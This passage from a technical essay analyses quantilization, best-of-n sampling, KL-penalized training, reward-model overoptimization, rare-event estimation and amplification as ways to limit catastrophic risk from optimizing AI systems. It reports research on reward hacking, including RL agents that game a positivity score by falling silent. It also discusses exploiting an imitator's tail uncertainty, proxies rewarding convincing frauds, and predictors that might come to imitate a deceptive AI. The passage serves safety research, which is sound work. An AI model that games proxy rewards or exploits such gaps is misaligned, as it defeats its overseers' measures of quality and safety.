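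This can go wrong when the variation affects which choice is sensible, as when the predictor changes the temperature while someone is deciding whether to wear a jacket. Another option is to base the probabilities on an impact penalty instead of human behavior, so that lower-impact actions are more likely. That provides plenty of variety, but the catastrophe rate would then depend on the penalty, and experience with human behavior would no longer be evidence about that rate.

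### Exploiting an imitator's uncertainty

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that even good imitators can make errors in the tail. The paper studies an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how a trusted person behaves and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. A reward-seeking agent may depart from this imitator only up to a limit on the KL divergence from agent to imitator.

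The first result is that an agent and a person can both have a small KL divergence from an imitator while the agent's divergence from the person is infinite. Suppose the person never takes some action and the imitator takes it once in a million times. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes an action the person never would.

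The main theorem concerns new situations. Any hypothesis about the person can be altered by adding a clause under which the person starts maximizing reward after some event that has never happened before, such as the first email to the White House. The two versions make identical predictions until that event, so no data from before it can favor the original. If the clause adds Δ bits to the program, the altered version keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. The imitator must therefore assign non-negligible probability to the person suddenly becoming a ruthless optimizer, even if the person would never do so.

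An agent can wait for the event and then act on that possibility, with a KL divergence of only about Δ bits. The divergence is small if the event and the goal are both simple to describe, and "maximize total reward" is very simple. More training data hardly helps, because there is always some simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

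The same reasoning applies to a quantilizer, which can raise the probability of the altered behavior by up to a factor of 1/q. If Δ is 100 bits, a quantilizer with q = one in a million adds at most about 20 bits, which isn't enough to make that behavior likely. But 2^−100 is only a lower limit on the weight the imitator gives it. How much weight an imitator gives inhuman behavior in practice is an empirical question.

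Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student, and an agent played the teacher. Another model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and that score was the agent's reward. Over a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments), the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral playing the teacher could be at most 10 or 20 nats.

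The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student often was too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent with a 20-nat budget used much of it early to establish the silence, then needed little more to continue it. It also switched from double to single spacing, which fit in more empty replies. The agent with 10 nats fell silent less reliably. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often.

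A quantilizer with q = one in a million has a KL divergence of about 13.8 nats from its base distribution, which is between the two budgets. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a q of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent found behavior that is much more likely under the model than among people.

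GPT-3.5-turbo, judging pairs of transcripts, chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. The evidence is limited, because there were only seven training runs and Cohen and colleagues discarded one in which the agent had learned too little. A silent teacher is also far from catastrophic. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can behave in simple, inhuman ways while its KL divergence from the base model stays small, but it doesn't test whether the behavior is simple *because* it earns a lot of reward, an important part of the theory.

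### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give a plan probabilities of one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and zero, the plan gets zero. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

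With suitable settings, the true description of the person is very likely to be in the set. The imitator then never makes an action more likely than the person does, which restores the quantilizer's original bound. If μ(a) is the probability that the person takes action a and ν(a) is the imitator's probability, then

P(a) ≤ ν(a)/q ≤ μ(a)/q.

The pessimistic imitator requests help less often over time, but the plausible hypotheses are likely to differ most about what a researcher would do on the way to an unprecedented discovery. The imitator would then give the cure a lower probability than it has under human behavior, perhaps zero, and request help. This makes the bound trustworthy but makes p even smaller. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where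 a catastrophe is possible.

### Is imitation itself safe?

Cohen and Hutter, two of the same researchers, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that imitation without further optimization is probably safe. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that even if someone did, very few people in that position would accept human extinction. An advanced imitator should imitate humans well, and an AI that did both would be imitating them terribly.

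They also answer six arguments that an imitator could still be dangerous. In one, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI, argues that accurate prediction requires deciding what to think about, and that a part of the system that makes these decisions might seek control over the world in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would only ever have seen its choices affect a computation. The simplest explanation of its experience is that its choices affect nothing else, so it would have no reason to try to influence the outside world.

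Christiano argues that a good predictor considers many explanations of its data, including that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing the data on purpose. If the predictor came to believe this, the beings could insert well-timed "mistakes" that gave them influence over our world. To do this, they would have to pick our world from all the worlds they might target. Cohen and Hutter reply that a hypothesis that picks our world in the same way, but without the beings, is simpler and explains the data equally well.

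A remaining worry is that the model could learn a reasoning system with goals of its own. A human brain takes a lot of information to describe, so a learner biased toward short explanations might instead learn a compact system that reasons about what people would say. With early language models, the easiest way to get planning seemed to be to have them imitate people who plan, but that may not remain true of more capable predictors.

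Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is safe is compatible with the theorem about exploiting it. An imitator that does something inhuman once in a million draws is an excellent imitator, and at q = 1 it is nearly as safe as the person it imitates. When q is one in a million, it may do the inhuman thing every time. The argument therefore supports using human imitation as a base distribution, but it does little to show that selecting heavily from that distribution is safe. It also covers only the imitation of humans, so it is less relevant if the prompt asks for abilities that no human has.

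### How small a rate can researchers measure?

Designers can sample from a learned base distribution as often as they like, which they can't do with real people. If they measure the model's own h, the result accounts for its prediction errors and any non-human authors it imitates. In the earlier example where conditioning raised p to one in 10,000, limiting the worst-case chance of catastrophe to 1% requires h to be below one in a million. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3 million sampled plans without a catastrophe. A language model could write that many, but someone would have to judge whether each one was catastrophic.

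Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the general problem of estimating probabilities too small for random sampling. In small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, they found that searching for inputs that trigger the rare output and correcting for the search worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice on a random input, with rates as low as one in a billion, in models with one, two or four layers. For the rarest tokens, the older search methods often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero.

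Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) have measured the smallest rates on larger models, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Like Angell and colleagues, they use importance sampling, but they sample from a copy of the model retrained to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. Their main tests measured how often a chosen token appears in an output of up to 50 tokens, because they could calculate the correct rate independently. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion outputs to measure a rate of one in a billion to within about 10%.

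In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged. They pause partly written outputs at intervals, copy those that seem to be heading toward the rare event, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights to compensate. The table compares these results with those of Angell and colleagues.

| Source | Model | Event | Rates estimated |
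|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Several, including Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answer to a harmful request | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answer, three types of request | 1 in 400 to 1 in 26 |
| Liu and colleagues | A 33-million-parameter story writer | Toxic story | About 1 in 80,000 |
| Parulekar and Liu | One to four layers | A chosen token is the top choice | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion |
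| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) | A chosen token appears | Down to 1 in a billion |

Researchers can therefore measure one-in-a-billion rates for simple events in small models, but for harmful answers from a model with 8 billion parameters, the limit is closer to one in 10,000, a hundred times too high for the example. Some methods can't measure one-in-a-billion rates even for simple events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a random search guided by a score. When Yang and colleagues tested it on chosen tokens, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

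A catastrophic plan is also much harder to recognize than a token. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless plan in 1,000, the measured rate can't fall much below that without human review. If the judge misses a whole type of catastrophe, the measured rate will be too low. The method of Yang and colleagues has a similar weakness, because the retrained copy may concentrate on some ways of producing the event and miss others. They acknowledge that their samples can't rule this out. Even on chosen tokens, their estimates for the rarest events in GPT-2 Small, using 128 samples each, could typically be off by a factor of about 15. If the true worst-case risk were 15%, the estimate could be 1%.

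Extrapolation has been applied to larger models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts about dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the actual value. It also forecast how often different system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking options in multiple-choice questions. But it assumed that test queries and later queries came from the same distribution. Asking a model to write as an exceptional scientist changes that distribution, so measurements made with an ordinary prompt may not apply. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

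## Best-of-n sampling and penalized training in language models

Language model developers already use two methods that resemble quantilization. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Training with a *KL penalty* changes the model to raise the proxy score, but subtracts points for moving away from the original model's behavior. In both cases the original model is the base distribution, and the proxy score usually comes from a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Only best-of-n limits the density ratio as a quantilizer does.

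### Drawing n answers and keeping the best

The optimizer with a 19-bit output in the cancer example was in effect a best-of-n sampler with n = 524,288. An answer is at most n times as likely to appear among n draws as in a single draw, so the density ratio and the cost multiplier are at most n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution. Let F(a) be the probability that one draw scores no higher than answer a, and F⁻(a) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-n returns a with probability

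F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ.

F(a) and F⁻(a) differ by γ(a). Raising both to the power n multiplies that difference by at most n, and by close to n only for answers near the top of the ranking. Best-of-n therefore lacks a quantilizer's sharp cut-off. With n = 100, it returns an answer from outside the top 1% about 37% of the time, which a quantilizer with q = 0.01 never does. Both methods make any answer at most 100 times as likely as it is under the original model, but on average the quantilizer's choice outranks 99.5% of that model's answers, compared with 99% for best-of-n.

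On a one-in-a-million problem, at least one of n draws is a solution with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of a cure | Draws needed by best-of-n | Quantilizer's cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105,000 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 693,000 | 500,000 |
| 90% | 2.3 million | 900,000 |
| 99% | 4.6 million | 990,000 |

The number of draws is only an upper bound on the multiplier. If the score is 1 for a cure and 0 for everything else, and ties break at random, best-of-n with 693,000 draws has the same distribution as a quantilizer with q = 2 in a million. The true multiplier is then 500,000, because some draws only produce a second or third cure. If the score ranks some cures above others, the top-ranked one can become nearly 693,000 times as likely as before.

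Best-of-n's KL divergence from the original model is also limited, to at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 12.4 nats for 693,000 draws. Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, which earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the cancer project, an even chance of a cure takes 6.2 nats, half of what the formula gives. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extends the bound to cases where different answers can have the same score.

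### Training with a KL penalty

Penalized training looks for the policy P with the highest value of

expected score − β · KL(P‖γ),

where β is the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

With a score of 0 or 1, penalized training also gives the same distribution as the quantilizer. Setting β to about 0.072 gives an even chance of a cure. The methods differ when something scores higher than a real cure. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 2 to a strange plan that researchers would propose once in a billion times. At this β, each point multiplies an answer's weight by a million, so the strange plan's weight rises a trillionfold. The trained policy outputs it 99.8% of the time, while best-of-n with 693,000 draws returns it at most 0.07% of the time.

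A maximum score would limit the density ratio of the ideal solution to at most e^(range of scores/β), but Mroueh notes that most reward models have no maximum score. Replacing each score with its percentile rank would lower the limit further, to about 1/β when β is small.

Developers often choose a target for the KL divergence instead and adjust β to stay near it. This doesn't bound the density ratio either, because KL divergence is an average. If the original model takes a harmful action with probability h, and the new policy takes it with probability s but otherwise behaves the same, the divergence is

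s·log(s/h) + (1 − s)·log((1 − s)/(1 − h)).

For h = one in a billion and s = 10%, this divergence is only 1.75 nats, although the harmful action is now 100 million times as likely. The table gives the worst case for several KL budgets at the same h. For comparison, a quantilizer without ties has a divergence of log(1/q).

| KL divergence | Worst case for any policy | Worst case for a quantilizer |
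|---|---|---|
| 0.15 nats | 1% | 1.2 in a billion |
| 1.75 nats | 10% | 6 in a billion |
| 10 nats | 52% | 2 in 100,000 |

A KL budget limits the risk only very weakly. If the harmful action were a thousand times rarer, the quantilizer's worst case would fall a thousandfold, but a policy with a KL budget of 2.4 nats could still take that action 10% of the time. The budget also has to be fairly large to be useful on a hard problem. An even chance of a cure requires 6.2 nats, and a policy allowed that much could instead cause the catastrophe 33% of the time, whereas a quantilizer with an even chance of a cure causes it at most 0.05% of the time.

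These are worst cases, and training may never produce such a policy. But the silent teacher that Cohen and colleagues trained suggests that training sometimes produces a similar one.

### From KL penalties to quantilizers

KL penalties and quantilizers are two ends of one family. The *Rényi divergence* of order α is

D_α(P‖γ) = 1/(α − 1) · log E[(P(a)/γ(a))^(α−1)],

with the average taken over the policy's own actions. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to large density ratios, and as α goes to infinity only the largest ratio counts. An agent that maximizes its expected score minus a multiple of this divergence is the usual penalized policy at α = 1 and a quantilizer at α = ∞.

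The next table compares three policies with almost the same KL divergence. The figures for best-of-n are upper limits from Mroueh's formulas.

| Policy | KL (α = 1) | α = 2 | α = ∞ | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.174 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 5.7 |
| Best of 15 | 1.77 | 2.05 | 2.71 | 15 |
| Takes a one-in-a-billion action 10% of the time | 1.75 | 16.1 | 18.4 | 100 million |

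Several researchers favor a penalty based on the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the policy's average density ratio minus 1 and is closely related to α = 2. Under this penalty, an answer's density ratio grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. Here is how the methods handle the strange plan with a score of 2, if each is set to give an even chance of a cure when no such plan exists.

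| Method | Chance of a cure | Chance of the strange plan |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Chi-squared penalty | 50% | 0.1% |
| Best of 693,000 | 50% | 0.07% |
| Quantilizer, q = 2 in a million | 50% | 0.05% |

One difficulty with always penalizing the largest ratio is that training measures the ratio only on sampled actions. If a policy takes some terrible action once in 10,000 times, about 90% of batches of 1,000 samples don't include it, and the largest ratio in those batches looks fine.

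Changing α doesn't solve the problem of rare solutions either. Suppose a system can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way people do, so its imitation of a person almost never completes one. With a penalty at α = ∞, the system rarely solves the puzzle unless the penalty is very weak. With a lower α it may solve the puzzle, but possibly by a method that no person would use. If the imitation succeeds with probability p, then under any penalty, a policy that succeeds with probability s has a density ratio of at least s/p on some solution.

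### When more draws make answers worse

The bounds so far concern hidden harm. Most experiments ask a more ordinary question, which is whether the selected answers are any good.

Because human judgments are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true quality. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labeled by the gold model. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling with up to 60,000 draws.

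The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n closely followed the curve

gain = d(a − b·d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. On this curve, the whole gain is gone by four times the divergence at which it peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results at 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing.

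Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't measurably improve the gold score at any given divergence, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. They also noted that a very small, well-targeted change could substantially alter a model's behavior while keeping the KL divergence small, which is the weakness described above. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that direct methods, which train on preferences without a separate reward model, overoptimize too, and that the reinforcement learning version of the curve also fits them.

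*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures how much preference data heavier selection needs. The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The proxies were tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and for each proxy the researchers found the n with the highest gold score. That peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, though a plain logarithm did about as well, at 99%.

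Their theory explains why the growth is so slow. If true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a policy with KL divergence K and a reward model trained on M comparisons can gain at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2M))),

even if every comparison is relevant to every prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit. For the 12.4 nats of best-of-693,000, that point is at about 127,000 comparisons. This is a minimum, and the requirement could be far higher. The paper's own construction compares every pair in a set of answers, which at this scale would take about 32 billion comparisons.

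If a bounded measure of true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, it also changes direction at most once as n grows. A developer could then find the best n by increasing it until quality starts to fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states this theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general because the theorem needs the condition on the proxy score.

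Rare solutions can easily violate that condition. Suppose answers are ranked by proxy score. The bottom 90% are useless, and the next 9.9% are useful. Nearly all of the top 0.1% are convincing frauds, but the top one in a million are real breakthroughs.

| Draws n | Chance that the selected answer is useful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 50 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 693,000 | 50% |
| 10 million | More than 99.9% |

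A developer who stopped testing at 10,000 would settle on about 50 draws and miss the breakthroughs. The opposite error is more worrying, because quality can rise steadily through every n tested and then collapse at a larger one.

In milder conditions, the single peak seems common. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the highest-scoring few percent. As the number of draws increased, true quality rose and then fell. When the misleading region was the top 5%, a softened version of best-of-n, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer, did about 10% better from around 50 draws onward. They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. True quality also peaked and declined in some of these runs. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, finds the peak from answers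 that have both a proxy score and a true score. It would be hard to use on a problem that only one answer in a million solves, because 12,600 answers have only about a 1% chance of including a solution.

More draws don't always lower accuracy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested best-of-n on school math (GSM8K), harder math (MATH), and the math and chemistry questions from a general knowledge test (MMLU). The table shows how the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, changed with 8,192 draws instead of one.

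| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

The same amount of selection hurt with the weakest reward model and helped a great deal with the others. The MMLU and MATH results have wide margins of error, so the two smallest changes there may be noise. Huang and colleagues also tried applying a chi-squared penalty through sampling, without retraining the model. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, the penalty turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain. With the strongest, it did slightly worse than best-of-n.

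### The size of the largest errors

Whether heavy selection works depends partly on how often the proxy makes very large errors. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if such errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Wealth and earthquake damage have heavy-tailed distributions.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy score and almost no KL divergence from the original model, while its answers are no better than the original model's. For example, suppose the reward model overrates an answer by more than t points with probability 1/t². A policy that picks such answers with probability 10/t gains at least 10 points on average. Its KL divergence is 0.08 nats at t = 1,000 and only 0.00015 nats at t = one million. But in the second case those answers are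 10 million times as likely as under the original model, so a limit on the density ratio would have prevented the change.

A quantilizer would not necessarily do well here. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among answers whose score exceeds a threshold, which is how a quantilizer chooses. If the score's errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to its level without selection, though the quantilizer's bound on hidden harm still holds.

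If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

Tests of two open reward models found little sign of heavy tails. The scores of 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails. A direct search found some overrated text, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would take 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are encouraging for ordinary use, but 16,000 samples show little about the top one in a million, and future reward signals might come from heavier-tailed sources, such as financial returns.

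El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how selective a decision-maker can safely be. They keep the top fraction q of options by some measure and check whether a higher score still indicates a better option within that group. When the errors follow a power law, a common type of heavy tail, the correlation within the group can turn negative, and further selection then does harm. They suggest keeping q no smaller than ε = √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between the measure and the goal. For normally distributed errors, a much smaller q is safe, roughly e^(−1/(2ε²)).

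| Smallest fraction kept | Correlation needed, power-law errors | Correlation needed, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.99995 | 0.95 |
| 1 in a million | 0.9999999999995 | 0.98 |

A good but imperfect score could pick out a one-in-a-million solution if its errors were normally distributed, but no realistic score could if they followed a power law. Nobody can tell from a sample of ordinary answers which case applies, because the two kinds of error differ mostly in the tail.

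### How well the original model covers good answers

Selection also depends on *coverage*, meaning how much probability the original model gives to good answers. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) calls this the central premise of methods that select among samples, since they can only uncover what the model already produces. Huang and colleagues turn it into a lower bound. Let C be the average density ratio of the policy that a developer would like to match, and let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the original model's answers. For any selection method, there are cases where the result falls short of the desired policy by at least

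¼ · √(C · ε²).

In the cancer project, a policy that always finds a cure has C = one million. To get the lower bound below 0.1, ε² must be below about one in 6 million. If each error is all or nothing, the reward model can misjudge at most one attempt in 6 million. Gillen's proposal has the same problem, as does every method that relies on an imperfect score of this kind.

Best-of-n has two sources of loss. One shrinks as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other, on the order of √(n·ε²), grows with n because more draws are also more likely to include a badly overrated answer. When answers are either right or wrong, best-of-n with a well-chosen n does nearly as well as any method can. On tasks with finer gradations of quality, it can do noticeably worse than the chi-squared method.

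Laidlaw and colleagues reach a related guarantee by a different route. They call a score a good proxy if it has a correlation r above zero with the true reward across the base policy's behavior. A policy's gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is then at least

(1/r) · (gain in proxy score − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

where the proxy gain is also in standard deviations and χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. In their language model experiment, a large reward model again stood in for true quality. The base policy scored 16.4. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered this to 9.2, while a KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and a chi-squared penalty to 16.9.

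On rare tasks, the guarantee looks surprisingly good, but it relies on a value of r that is hard to estimate. For an even chance of an apparent cure, the proxy gain is about 500 standard deviations and χ² is about 250,000. If r is 0.9 and real cures are as common as apparent ones, the chance of a real cure is at least 31%. However, r then depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-million attempts. A designer who checks 10,000 ordinary attempts will probably see no cures, real or apparent, and so can't estimate r.

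The correlation also depends on catastrophes. Suppose one cure in 1,000 causes a catastrophe as bad as 1,000 cures are good. The harm then cancels the benefit, r is zero, and the theorem doesn't apply. The foundation couldn't know that r is positive unless it already knew that cures are safe enough on average.

### Answer quality and catastrophe

These experiments measured average preference scores, correct answers to exam questions, or performance in simulations. None measured catastrophes. On a math test, a dangerous wrong answer counts the same as a harmless one. An average can also improve while the worst outcomes become more common. If 99.9% of answers get slightly better and 0.1% become disastrous, the disastrous ones lower the average by at most 0.001 on a test that scores every answer between 0 and 1.

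The tests are also too small to rule out rare harms. If a researcher inspected one selected answer for each of Khalaf and colleagues' 800 prompts and found nothing catastrophic, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.4% on the rate of catastrophic answers. A gold reward model is itself a proxy, and Laidlaw and colleagues decided not to train a language model directly on theirs because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

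The results therefore can't confirm or refute the quantilizer's bound. Quality can rise while the risk of catastrophe grows, and it may fall merely because the answers have become repetitive or silly.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) does address catastrophe, but only in theory. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behavior is safe. The danger it describes comes from extraordinary competence. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results, much as an intermediate q did for the investment program. But a capability level that is safe and valuable can still be too low to find a cure that one researcher in a million would find.

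## Improving the base distribution in rounds

The foundation could also try to make cures common in the base distribution before it quantilizes. It would select mildly, train a model on the attempts it kept, and use that model as the base distribution for another mild selection. If each round keeps the best half of the attempts, its selection can at most double the expected harm of the distribution it started from.

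### Twenty rounds of keeping the best half

Suppose a model imitates cancer researchers perfectly. The foundation ranks the model's attempts by proxy score, keeps the best half, and trains a new model to imitate those. No attempt is more than twice as likely under the new model as under the old one. These limits multiply, so after 20 rounds an attempt can be 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as it was among human researchers. If the score never changes, keeping the best half twice is the same as keeping the best quarter once, so the 20th model matches a single quantilizer with q = 2⁻²⁰. It finds a cure every time, but its safety guarantee is as weak as that quantilizer's.

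Imitation errors accumulate in the same way. Suppose the new model in each round puts a share ε of its probability on plans outside the selected half. Later rounds can double the first round's error 19 times and the second round's 18 times. The total error can reach about a million times ε, as it can when a quantilizer selects equally heavily in one step.

Working in rounds can save a lot of computation if the score gives partial credit. A thousand samples may be enough to tell the better half from the worse in each round, so 20 rounds use 20,000 samples instead of a million. In the cancer project only cures score points, so the first thousand samples will almost certainly tie, and keeping half of them at random doesn't improve the base distribution.

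More importantly, working in rounds makes rare errors in the score common enough to notice. Suppose again that one researcher in 100,000 would fake a cure convincingly. An inspector who reads 1,000 human attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing a fake. After ten rounds, fakes make up about 1% of the model's output, so 1,000 attempts contain about ten of them. The inspector can then correct the score before the next ten rounds make nearly every output a fake. This works only for errors that an inspector can recognize.

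### Fresh evidence about each new model

The last model's multiplier of a million is relative to human researchers. The foundation can measure the multiplier from a later model instead, but only if it has evidence about that model's own catastrophe rate. The table uses the rule of three to show how many attempts without a catastrophe the foundation would need to keep the worst-case risk at 1% when it quantilizes each model at q = p.

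| Rounds completed | Chance of a cure in one draw | Multiplier relative to human researchers | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 1 | 300 million |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 300,000 |
| 15 | 3.3% | 33,000 | 9,000 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 million | 300 |

In every row, the clean attempts would include about 300 cures. The rounds make those cures take much less work to produce, but someone still has to check whether each one is safe. By the time those checks are done, the foundation has its cure, so the evidence mainly helps with the next disease. Anyone trusting the first cure would have to rely on evidence from easier problems and assume that the model behaves the same way on harder ones.

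In the comments on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, the reader who suggested asking a model for outputs in the top 5% makes a similar proposal, called "online generative modeling". The model's outputs go back into its training data, which raises the scores in the data and so raises the top 5%. The designer could keep asking for the work of a fairly good biologist, and the work that the model produced in response would improve. If each generation of outputs fully replaced the data before it, five generations could multiply the probability of an action by 20⁵, or 3.2 million.

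The reader didn't know whether this would be safer than asking for a brilliant biologist directly. Jermyn thought gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch from imitating people to imitating a deceptive AI, but didn't find this very comforting. A series of small changes could still lead from an average person to a dangerous system. Gradual change gives the designer more chances to test the model, but the tests have to be good enough to detect the problem.

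### Combining many ordinary steps

Christiano's proposal, *amplification*, makes solutions more common without selecting for unusual people. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and passing those to assistants, who may split them again. Designers train a model to imitate the person and assistants working together, then use copies of it as the assistants in the next round. *Factored cognition* is the broader idea that people can solve hard problems through many small, separate pieces of thinking.

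*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by the research organization Ought, describes a worker who has 15 minutes for each short task and an algorithm that can call on the worker at most n times. Ought's *Recursive amplification* gives a fixed-depth recipe. At depth 0 the worker answers directly, at depth 1 the worker first gets answers to subquestions, and at depth 2 those subquestions have subquestions of their own. If each question leads to five others, a tree of depth 3 contains 156 questions and takes 39 hours of work at 15 minutes per question.

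No step in this tree has to be unusual, yet the whole tree may solve problems that almost nobody could solve in 15 minutes. If it samples every answer at q = 1, its multiplier relative to a tree of real people is 1. But the foundation has experience with individual workers, not with large trees of them. If the expected harms of the answers add up, 156 answers cause at most 156 times the expected harm of one. If the answers are harmless separately but dangerous together, like the trades that spelled out a hostile program, the safety of individual workers is little evidence that the tree is safe.

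Dividing a task into steps also means that selection takes fewer tries. In the earlier task, people get each of 20 decisions right half the time, so finding a complete correct plan takes about a million tries. If someone can check each step and ask for another attempt when it is wrong, each step takes two tries on average, or 40 in total.

The final plans have the same distribution either way, so the worst-case multiplier over whole plans is still about a million. The adversary can put all the hidden cost on plans with 20 correct steps. The multiplier falls to 2 only if each step has its own separate cost, since checking then at most doubles each step's expected cost.

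An imperfect checker is much less of a problem when it checks steps. In the next table, the checker accepts all correct work and some share of wrong work.

| Wrong work the checker accepts | Chance an accepted plan is correct, checking each step | Chance an accepted plan is correct, checking only whole plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 82% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 15% | About 1 in 100,000 |

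This is a strong argument for splitting up a task when people can judge the steps. In research they often can't, because it may take years to find out that a promising step doesn't help.

Carey regards imitating human reasoning through factored cognition as theoretically safe, but expects it mainly to make thinking faster rather than better. Speed would still help with rare solutions, because a system that works like an ordinary researcher but a million times faster could make a million attempts in the time a person makes one.

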